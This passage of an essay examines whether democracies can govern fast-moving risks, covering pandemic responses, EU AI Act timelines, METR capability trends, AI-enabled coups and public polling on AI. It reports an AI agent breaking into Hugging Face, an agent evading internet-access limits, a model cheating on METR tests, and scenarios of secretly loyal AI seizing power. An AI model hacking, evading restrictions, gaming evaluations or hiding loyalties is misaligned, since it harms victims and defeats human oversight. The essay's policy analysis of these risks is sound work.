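Early research suggested that democracy slowed governments' responses to the pandemic. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) found that within the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, the stronger democracies were slower to start restrictions such as lockdowns and school closures, though more likely to follow nearby countries. Copying a neighbour saves time on deciding, but the neighbour may be wrong or have a different epidemic.

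People in democracies seem to have cooperated more with COVID-19 restrictions. Oxford Martin School's *Democracies have responded more effectively to COVID-19 than autocracies, study shows* (2020) describes a working paper on 111 countries. Autocracies imposed harsher restrictions, but when democracies introduced the same measures, people's movements fell about 20 percent more. This may be because people trusted the government more, or because more of them had jobs they could do from home.

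Democracies also reported more Covid deaths. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes two explanations. Either autocracies controlled the virus better because they could restrict people's freedom more easily, or they undercounted their dead. Most of the studies it reviews favoured the first explanation.

Researchers can check the official counts against excess mortality, which is deaths from all causes minus the number expected from earlier years. A health ministry can hide Covid deaths by defining them narrowly, but a rise in total deaths is harder to hide. Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, compared the two measures for 93 countries with usable death records, from March 2020 to December 2021, and found that the autocracies' apparent advantage disappeared. After adjusting for differences such as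 age and income, they estimated that the most autocratic countries left 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people out of their official count each month than the most democratic countries. In a country of 50 million, that would be about 6,350 deaths a month.

The same analysis suggests that democracies had somewhat lower excess mortality, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that autocracies hid deaths. The result was only marginally significant, and it was not even that when Neumayer and Plümper added countries whose total deaths the World Health Organization had to estimate. Their model also holds constant the number of reported infections and the strictness of the rules. A government that acts early saves lives mainly by preventing infections, so the model captures little of the benefit of acting early.

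Democracies may also have been slow to lift restrictions. According to PoliSciData, Luigi Curini, Gianmarco Daniele and Piero Stanig found that OECD governments copied one another when they tightened the rules but not when they relaxed them. Curini argues in an article for IREF, a free-market think tank, that copying was politically safe because a government could point to its neighbours if a policy failed. This gave politicians a reason to close schools together and much less reason to reopen them first. But they may also have had good reason to check how their own hospitals were coping before reopening, which would make the difference less worrying.

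China's sudden exit from its zero-Covid lockdown policy shows how badly a fast decision can turn out without preparation. The government dropped most of the rules in December 2022, at the start of winter. Only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster dose, although there had been plenty of time to vaccinate them. The authorities reported about 60,000 hospital deaths between 8 December and 12 January. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) used obituaries from three Chinese universities to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January. The evidence is thin, and their range is 0.7 to 4.4 million.

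Even so, zero-Covid probably saved many lives. The United States, with less than a quarter of China's population, had recorded more than a million Covid deaths by then, so on the central estimate China still lost a smaller share of its people. China failed in how it ended the policy, and Neumayer and Plümper's data stop a year too early to include the ending.

### Five years to regulate a moving target

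Artificial intelligence is a harder test than the pandemic, because governments can't copy a response that has worked before. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member governments agreed on its content in December 2023 and finished adopting it in May 2024.

Duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, began in August 2025. But Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission couldn't investigate or fine these companies until 2 August 2026. The EU therefore took about three years to decide on the rules and another two to make them enforceable. In July 2026, while the Commission was still waiting for these powers, an AI agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

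Rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, will take longer still. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

AI models have changed a great deal in the meantime. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, measures their progress by their time horizon, the length of task they have a 50% chance of completing. Length means how long a skilled person would need, and the model is often much faster. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The table below sets the law's dates beside METR's estimates, most of them taken from *Why it's getting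 harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Date | The AI Act | A leading model's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes it | |
| March 2023 | | GPT-4: 4 minutes |
| May 2024 | EU completes its adoption | |
| December 2024 | | o1: 40 minutes |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | GPT-5: 3 hours |
| February 2026 | | Claude Opus 4.6: 12 hours |
| May 2026 | | Claude Mythos Preview: at least 16 hours |
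| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties begin | |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products | |

Going from 4 minutes to 16 hours is a 240-fold increase in about three years, but the recent figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with the tasks METR used.

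METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

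The models are less impressive where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that software tasks don't represent human work in general. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend suggests.

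Even if the critics are right about the level, the models improve quickly compared with the pace of legislation. The main high-risk duties were due in August 2026, so the postponement lasts 16 months. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow sixteenfold in that time. A rule that depends on what models can do may therefore be out of date before it applies. The law would still be useful, because its rule that chatbots must identify themselves works however capable they become.

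China was much faster. It published draft rules for chatbots and similar services in April 2023 and put a softened version into force that August. The rules require these services to uphold "core socialist values", and no opposition party could block this requirement.

Democracies can act quickly if they bypass veto players, but decisions made this way are easier to undo. President Biden regulated AI by executive order in October 2023, without waiting for Congress, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

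### What the delay was good for

Europe's slowness also prevented a serious mistake. The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI systems mainly according to their use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the law was still under negotiation, and the negotiators added such rules. If the EU had adopted the draft within a year, the law would have largely missed the models regulators now worry about most. The Commission would then have had to get an amendment through Parliament and the member governments, probably over the objections of companies that had already adapted to the old version.

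This is a good reply to people who want governments to act at once on a new technology, but it depends on governments learning something while they wait. The negotiators benefited from the delay because an event during it showed them what was missing. Governments learn much less if companies keep the relevant facts to themselves. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

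The later postponement is harder to defend as a chance to learn. The Commission said companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply, which is a sensible reason to wait. But large European companies had also lobbied for a pause, and it is difficult for outsiders to tell whether the Commission was being cautious or giving in to pressure. Delay also doesn't help if the harm becomes permanent while the government waits.

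### Buying speed with public control

Elected governments can act faster without giving up elections. They usually do this by letting an independent agency decide, granting emergency powers that expire, or writing rules that take effect automatically when something measurable happens. Each method takes some decisions away from the public's representatives, at least for a time.

Central banks are the best-known independent agencies. In 1997 a new British government let the Bank of England set interest rates. Ministers still choose the inflation target, but they can no longer cut rates to produce a boom before an election, as governments are tempted to do when voters judge them mainly on their last year. Parliament could take this power back with an ordinary law. The European Central Bank's independence rests on treaties that every EU country would have to agree to change, so voters there have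 given up far more control for much the same benefit.

Experts can also be slow to notice problems. British inflation passed 11 percent in October 2022, more than five times the Bank of England's target, after several central banks had described the rise as temporary. Everyone could see that the Bank had missed its target. Nobody has an equally clear measure of whether AI is safe, so the public would find it harder to tell whether an independent AI regulator was failing.

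The EU has delegated less than that. Its AI Office can demand documents, test models and impose fines without new legislation, but it is part of the Commission, which the European Parliament can dismiss. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes a panel of 60 independent experts who support the Office, and complaint and whistleblower channels that should help it notice problems sooner.

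Its ability to carry out decisions is more doubtful. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first requests for information in August 2026, on either the 24th (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) or the 29th (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). By late November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, while campaigners urged it to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

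When a legislature grants emergency powers, it gives up much more control, but for a shorter time. The British parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. Most of its temporary powers were to lapse after two years, and the House of Commons could vote every six months on whether to end them sooner. With an expiry date, veto players make the powers easier to reverse, because the powers lapse unless they consent to renewal. But ministers made most of England's lockdown rules under an older public health law, and often put them into force before Parliament had voted.

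Legislatures also tend to renew temporary powers they have granted. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 sections to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date protects the public only if representatives are willing to refuse an extension, and it fails if the government can jail the opposition first, as Indira Gandhi did.

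Automatic rules give up the least control in principle, since elected representatives write them in advance and can change them later. In April 2021 Germany passed a law that imposed night curfews and closures on any district where the seven-day total of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days. Politicians had to argue about this threshold only once. The restrictions ended when infections stayed below that level, and the law expired at the end of June.

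An automatic rule works only as well as the measurement it relies on. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. That is easy to check, but developers keep getting more from the same amount of computing, so the Commission can change the threshold. A rule based on what models can do would track the danger more closely but be much harder to apply. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested the same way. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

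## Can democracy check those who control advanced AI?

Voters can dismiss a president, but they can't dismiss the head of an AI company. They have to rely on elected officials to restrain him, and some of those officials may want the power of advanced AI for themselves. Democracy can check both only under three conditions:

- People can see the harm, or at least see what those in charge are doing.
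- They have time to respond before the harm becomes permanent.
- Those in charge depend on other people, who can refuse to cooperate.

Most arguments for democracy assume that rulers need other people's cooperation. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because he expects soldiers and officials to stop obeying him if he stays.

### Seeing the danger in time

When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed before the company responsible did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). John Dewey would have expected the victim to notice first. But outsiders can only notice what affects them, and Rose Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that companies already use some models without releasing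 them to the public.

The law now requires developers to disclose some of this. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*. Companies that sell shares to the public must also warn investors about risks. CBS News reports in *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* that such warnings took up almost a third of Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. The federal government has been less open. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government met the leading developers in August 2026 to clarify how it would regulate their most advanced models, but kept its rulebook private.

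Concentration of power is harder to notice than a hacking attack because it may not hurt anyone at first, and people often discover that they have lost power only when they try to use it. Suppose a company's models gradually take over the drafting of a ministry's reports. The ministry is pleased that the reports arrive on time, but the company gains influence over policy.

AI may also change too quickly for elections to keep up. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 4,000-fold between one presidential election and the next, though the trend may well end sooner. Hadshar warns that very fast progress could leave elections with little influence. Voters who learn by trial and error also do badly when a mistake can't be undone.

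### Why rulers have needed other people

In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They had tanks in Moscow, but the elite troops they needed to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him, officials to carry out his orders and workers to keep the economy going. If AI systems could do all these jobs and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone else's consent, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar.

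This could happen without a plot. In one of the paper's scenarios, a country hurries to replace its soldiers with robots because it fears a rival. The head of state asks that the robots obey him, which sounds reasonable because he commands the armed forces. The developers train them to obey both him and the law, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict.

The more people an illegal order depends on, the more likely it is that someone will refuse and expose it. Suppose an order needs the help of 100 officers, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If obedient AI systems replace 90 of them, only ten people have to comply, and the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

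Real officers watch one another instead of deciding independently, so people who stage coups try to look as if they have already won. AI systems could also be more reliable than officers, if their developers trained them to refuse every illegal order. But thousands of machines running the same model will tend to make the same decision, so one flaw in the training could affect them all, much as one newspaper can mislead a whole electorate.

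Forethought's researchers describe two other dangers. Someone could build an AI system that appears to serve a government but is secretly loyal to its builder. If that system helped build later ones, it could pass on its hidden loyalty. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone who might stop them.

Cooperation also matters outside the army. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Hadshar notes that anyone who needs so many workers has to persuade them that the project is at least acceptable. Governments also need people to work and pay taxes. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, politicians would have less reason to care whether everyone else was healthy and educated. Something similar may have happened in countries that depend on oil revenue, although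 political scientists disagree about how strong the effect is. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, perhaps because its democracy was already well established.

All of this depends on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the paper came out, and most of it also depends on armies and governments choosing to rely on such AI. Nobody can say how likely that is. But if AI can do the work of the people a ruler needs, he probably won't need them anymore, and elections alone have never stopped a ruler who had enough obedient soldiers.

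### Safeguards

Forethought's researchers recommend many safeguards, most of which aim to make sure that somebody can still refuse:

- Developers should train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone create hidden loyalties.
- Independent auditors should look for hidden loyalties, with access to the models and the data that developers trained them on.
- Security should protect a model even from the company's own senior executives.
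- Armies should buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup.
- Legislators from all the major parties should know what the most capable systems can do, and several independent bodies should have access to them.

"Obey the law" is hard to turn into instructions for an AI system, because in a constitutional crisis a president and a court may give opposite orders and each claim to be acting legally. An AI system that controlled the army would then be choosing who governed the country. The researchers admit they don't know what it should do. Rules that require several people to approve an order seem safer because they leave that choice to humans.

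A leader who wants unlimited power could also try to remove the safeguards. The researchers reply that he couldn't remove all of them by himself, and that many people would seize power only if given an easy opportunity. They also think that powerful people have a reason to agree on safeguards now, while none of them knows who will be able to seize power later. That reason weakens as soon as one of them gains a lead over the others.

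### If one project gets far ahead

Most of these safeguards assume that other people remain strong enough to insist on them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note labelled as work in progress, considers what would happen if they didn't. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with general human ability. The note argues that the first project to build it could become the world's government in practice, if four things are true:

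1. The project can make its AI do what it wants.
2. The project's governing board has the final say over what that is.
3. The AI improves itself so quickly that it soon becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human.
4. Nobody else catches up or steps in before the project is too powerful to stop.

The project would then decide what happened to everyone else, including whether to give any of its power back.

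Suppose, for illustration, that the four assumptions are independent and each has a 60 percent chance of being true. The chance that all four are true would be about 13 percent. The outcome would then be unlikely, but 13 percent is a lot for something nobody could reverse.

Forethought considers a private company the least likely to end up in this position, because the company's own government has far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over. But the government would then control the project, perhaps after a hasty takeover. The note therefore favours a project that several democracies run together from the start, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The agreement would expire after some years, and the members would then negotiate a new one. Each country's share of the votes would stay fixed until then, because future technology might let a country create new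 citizens quickly and outvote the rest.

The note defends leaving out other countries partly by comparing how many people gain a say. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number with a say by 100 million, while going from several hundred million to all eight billion multiplies it by only ten or so. This is a strange way to measure the gain, because it implies that giving a dictator nine equal partners would be worth as much as extending the vote from 800 million people to eight billion. John Stuart Mill's point about workers in Parliament also applies here, since even well-meaning democracies would tend to overlook the interests of Nigerians who had no vote in the project. The note makes a better, more practical argument that the United States would probably refuse to join a project governed by the whole world, and might then build AGI alone.

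### Spread the power or entrust it to a few?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a safety-minded company or a well-behaved AI. In *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on his blog Windows on Theory in which he speaks only for himself, he argues that the United States has thrived because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents "have all been saints or geniuses". He grants that the dangers are real, but so were the Soviet spies in Joseph McCarthy's day, and he thinks Americans gave up too much freedom to catch them.

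Like Karl Popper, Barak distrusts any plan that depends on finding good rulers. He says less about how to spread the power. He accepts that AI gets more capable as developers spend more on computing, which favours the few companies that can afford it, but he trusts legislators and the public to choose a different outcome.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made more specific proposals. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, because people who can protect themselves need a powerful protector less. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested making the most powerful AI chips stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. Each approval would cover all such chips or none, so a government couldn't shut down its rivals'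 chips while keeping its own running. Most veto players protect the status quo, but each of these bodies could halt it by withholding approval. The three bodies would become very powerful themselves, and it would be hard to keep a large country from making chips that work without approval.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why spreading power could be disastrous. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and humanity hasn't drawn one so far. But we couldn't have known in advance that nuclear weapons would need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made them at home, a few murderous people could have destroyed city after city. Bostrom argues that a world with such a technology would need extremely effective policing, perhaps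 with constant surveillance of everyone, and a way to make every country take part.

He doesn't claim that we live in such a world, and he acknowledges that the surveillance could make tyranny worse. His argument is still a serious problem for Barak. Checks and balances work when many people have to go wrong before a disaster happens. If one person can cause a disaster, giving the technology to more people makes disaster more likely.

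But Bostrom's argument doesn't settle whom to trust. Those who would leave dangerous AI to a few careful people need a reliable way to choose them and to remove them if they turn out badly. Popper thought no ideal of wise rule had solved this problem. Forethought's researchers offer a sensible compromise in which access depends on what the AI can do. Most people could have AI that gives good strategic advice. The people who secure important computer systems would be the first to get AI that finds weaknesses in those systems. AI that designs weapons would stay restricted, but several branches of government would oversee it so that nobody had sole control.

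Some people think such arrangements can't last, because superintelligence would end liberal democracy whoever built it, even a democratic government. Laws restrain powerful people only if someone can enforce them. If a government agency had an AI that could defeat any army, neither the president nor Congress could make the agency give it up, and democracy would continue only as long as the agency allowed it.

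This would be true if one project had an overwhelming lead. But other officials might see the lead coming and step in, and if several groups had similar systems, they could restrain one another. While a legislature is still stronger than the project, it can also require the project to open its training methods to inspection. The argument is therefore a good reason to act early, but not to give up. It also makes it tempting to build an AI that would defend democracy for ever, but if that AI protected all existing institutions, later generations couldn't improve them. Popper's view suggests protecting only the rule that lets people remove their rulers.

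In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal philosopher Scott Veitch (2025) argues that states, democratic or not, are already losing control. Large technology companies can move their business between countries, but regulators can't follow them across borders. Governments also buy these companies' products, often for policing and surveillance, and so have their own reasons for secrecy. Veitch also makes the bolder claim that courts can't call the actions of autonomous AI either legal or illegal, because the AI isn't a legal person.

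His points about borders and secrecy are well founded, but the bolder claim is doubtful. A dog isn't a legal person either, but courts still hold its owner responsible when it bites someone. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, note that the states didn't wait for federal AI rules. The suits may fail, but judges don't have to decide what kind of thing an AI is to rule on them.

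### Who can overrule an AI company?

OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with the directors. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

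The employees' threat to stop cooperating decided the outcome, although they used it to protect Altman, the chief executive. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. If AI had been doing most of their work, their threat wouldn't have saved Altman, but employees who wanted to stop a reckless chief executive wouldn't have had any leverage either.

Companies can also bind themselves with promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is understandable, since a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But the change made the promise weakest when the race is close,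 which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Outsiders could criticise the change, but they had no power to prevent it.

Later that year both companies did slow down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company halted some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

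The companies probably sacrificed a good deal by pausing, so it would be unfair to call these pauses empty gestures. The pauses also show that stopping is technically possible, which matters for any future law. But each company decided for itself what to stop, when to stop it and when it was safe to start again.

### A voluntary accord and a state law

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of promises about the safety of advanced AI. As Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains, each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for fixing what the auditors found. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means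 of enforcement.

The companies met officials again on 3 December. They agreed to hire an auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor may therefore start work a month before the standards are agreed.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while Enron was paying it more for consulting than for the audit. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public body to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The accord has no such body, and the companies choose their own auditors.

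Illinois has gone further with a law that requires outside safety audits. Its governor signed the law in July 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). It applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies can't withdraw from it as they can from the accord. But the annual audits don't start until 2028, and they check whether a company is complying with the law without letting the public decide what the company may build.

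Other states have acted too, and the federal government has tried to stop some of them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against banning state AI laws for ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against the original (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

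The White House told a Republican leader in Utah that an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker, was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate. Fiefia then challenged a sitting state senator in a primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Voters may have had other reasons to prefer him, but opposing the White House on AI did not stop him from winning. He plans to bring the bill back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

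Fifty state governments give a proposal fifty chances to pass, unlike extra veto players, who can each block it. One large state can change how a company behaves everywhere, because companies often find it easier to follow a single set of procedures. The industry objects that conflicting rules will burden small firms most. That is a reasonable worry about AI laws in general, but less so about Illinois's audits, which apply only to very large developers. In Congress, Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. That would answer some of the objection and keep the states' stronger rules.

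### When the government needs checking

Governments are still much stronger than AI companies. In 2026 the United States put export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models, then lifted them after the company added safeguards. An elected government with this power can protect the public from a company, but it can also make the company serve the government.

Anthropic had already clashed with the government that February, when it refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the same day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said had similar limits. Forethought's researchers had hoped that contracts would restrain governments, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. But it can punish the supplier and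 look for another. Defenders of the Pentagon reasonably say that elected officials, not a company's executives, should decide how the country defends itself. That argument is weaker when the dispute is about surveillance of the voters who are supposed to hold those officials to account.

In November 2026 Trump intervened in the leadership of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI depends on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had cultivated a close relationship with Trump. Huang resigned on 12 November over a national security scandal, while the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. On 17 November the board said it didn't intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump and his vice president then pressed the directors, who reinstated Huang by 23 November.

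A president's influence over a powerful company isn't always bad, since voters elect presidents and only shareholders choose directors. But the president had no formal role in this decision, and the public couldn't see what either side had offered the other. If political leaders and the heads of AI companies come to depend on each other for their jobs, neither has much reason to restrain the other.

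Voters could respond in the midterm elections of 3 November, when the Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. From January the new majority can demand documents and question officials and executives under oath. Several senators have already said they want to know why Trump intervened at Nvidia.

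But the Democrats will need Republican votes to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. So over the next two years, the election may do more to change what voters can find out about AI than to change AI law.

If a president tried to use AI to make himself impossible to remove, voters would depend on people inside the government to refuse to help him. In January 2021 Trump called Brad Raffensperger, the Republican official in charge of Georgia's elections, and asked him to "find 11,780 votes", one more than the margin by which he had lost the state. Raffensperger refused. Forethought's researchers are especially worried about replacing the staff of electoral commissions with AI systems that are loyal to the head of state, because then there might be nobody in Raffensperger's position to refuse.

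## Does the public have a say in how AI is built and used?

For years, most Americans have wanted AI to develop more slowly. In July 2023, a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters found that 72 percent wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023). In October 2026, an Associated Press-NORC poll of American adults found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

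If anyone in power were tracking what the public wants, in the sense of doing it because the public wants it, this preference should have had some effect by now. It has clearly affected where companies can build data centres, but there is much less sign that it has affected how they build the models.

### What people want, and from whom

A large majority also wants more regulation. In June and July 2026, 68 percent of 1,320 American adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent thought it had done too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

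They don't expect the government to regulate well, though. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. If both surveys describe the same public, at least 35 percent of Americans want more regulation from a government they don't trust to do it.

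Most of this polling is American. An earlier KPMG study of 17 countries, which Axios also reported, found that 71 percent of people thought AI needed regulation. The share who were confident in their government's ability to regulate it was 86 percent in China, 49 percent in the United States and 45 percent in Britain. People in China may be more satisfied with their regulators, or they may be more guarded when answering surveys.

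People's views as citizens also differ from their behaviour as customers. About half of American adults use chatbots. In an October 2026 poll, 57 percent thought AI was bad for society, but 50 percent thought it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A company that looks only at its sales would see that people like its product but miss that many of them want the whole industry to slow down.

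### How the question changes the answer

Polls on whether states should be free to regulate AI are a good example of how much wording matters, because groups on each side have paid for them. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) campaigns against the power of big technology companies, while TechNet represents technology companies. *The AI Safety Majority* is from the AI Policy Institute, the cautious think tank behind the 2023 poll.

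| Sponsor | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight Project | Let states pass AI laws "so they can address local needs", or prohibit them so that companies don't face a patchwork | 57% let them, 24% prohibit, 18% not sure |
| TechNet | A single national policy, after hearing about the options | 76% prefer it |
| AI Policy Institute | Let states act until Congress does, let them act indefinitely, or bar them | About 50%, 20% and 16% |

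The same person could give the majority answer in all three polls if she wants one national law eventually but wants her state to act while Congress does nothing. The dispute in Washington was about whether to stop the states before a national law exists, and TechNet's result doesn't show that people want that. In late 2025, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, asked voters about blocking state laws, and they rejected the idea by about three to one.

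People are much less sure who should be in charge, and a politician could cite different polls to support different arrangements. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. A few months later, Annenberg asked people to choose between only the federal government and the states, and 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states and 33 percent weren't sure.

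*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, which found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Both could happen only if China slowed down too. When people have to choose between caution and speed, they mostly choose caution. Gallup found that 80 percent would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 percent would rather develop it as quickly as possible. But Gallup's question didn't mention China.

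Opinion can also move quickly. Opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent in the four months between Annenberg's two surveys. Among the 1,241 people Annenberg interviewed both times, the correlation between their spring and summer answers on data centres was 0.55, which means the spring answers account for only about 30 percent of the variation in the summer ones. Some of this change is careless answering, since the correlation was about the same when people reported how much they had heard about AI. Still, a government that followed every poll on AI would be following fairly unstable opinions. The general wish for caution has been steadier than opinions on any particular measure.

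### What governments did

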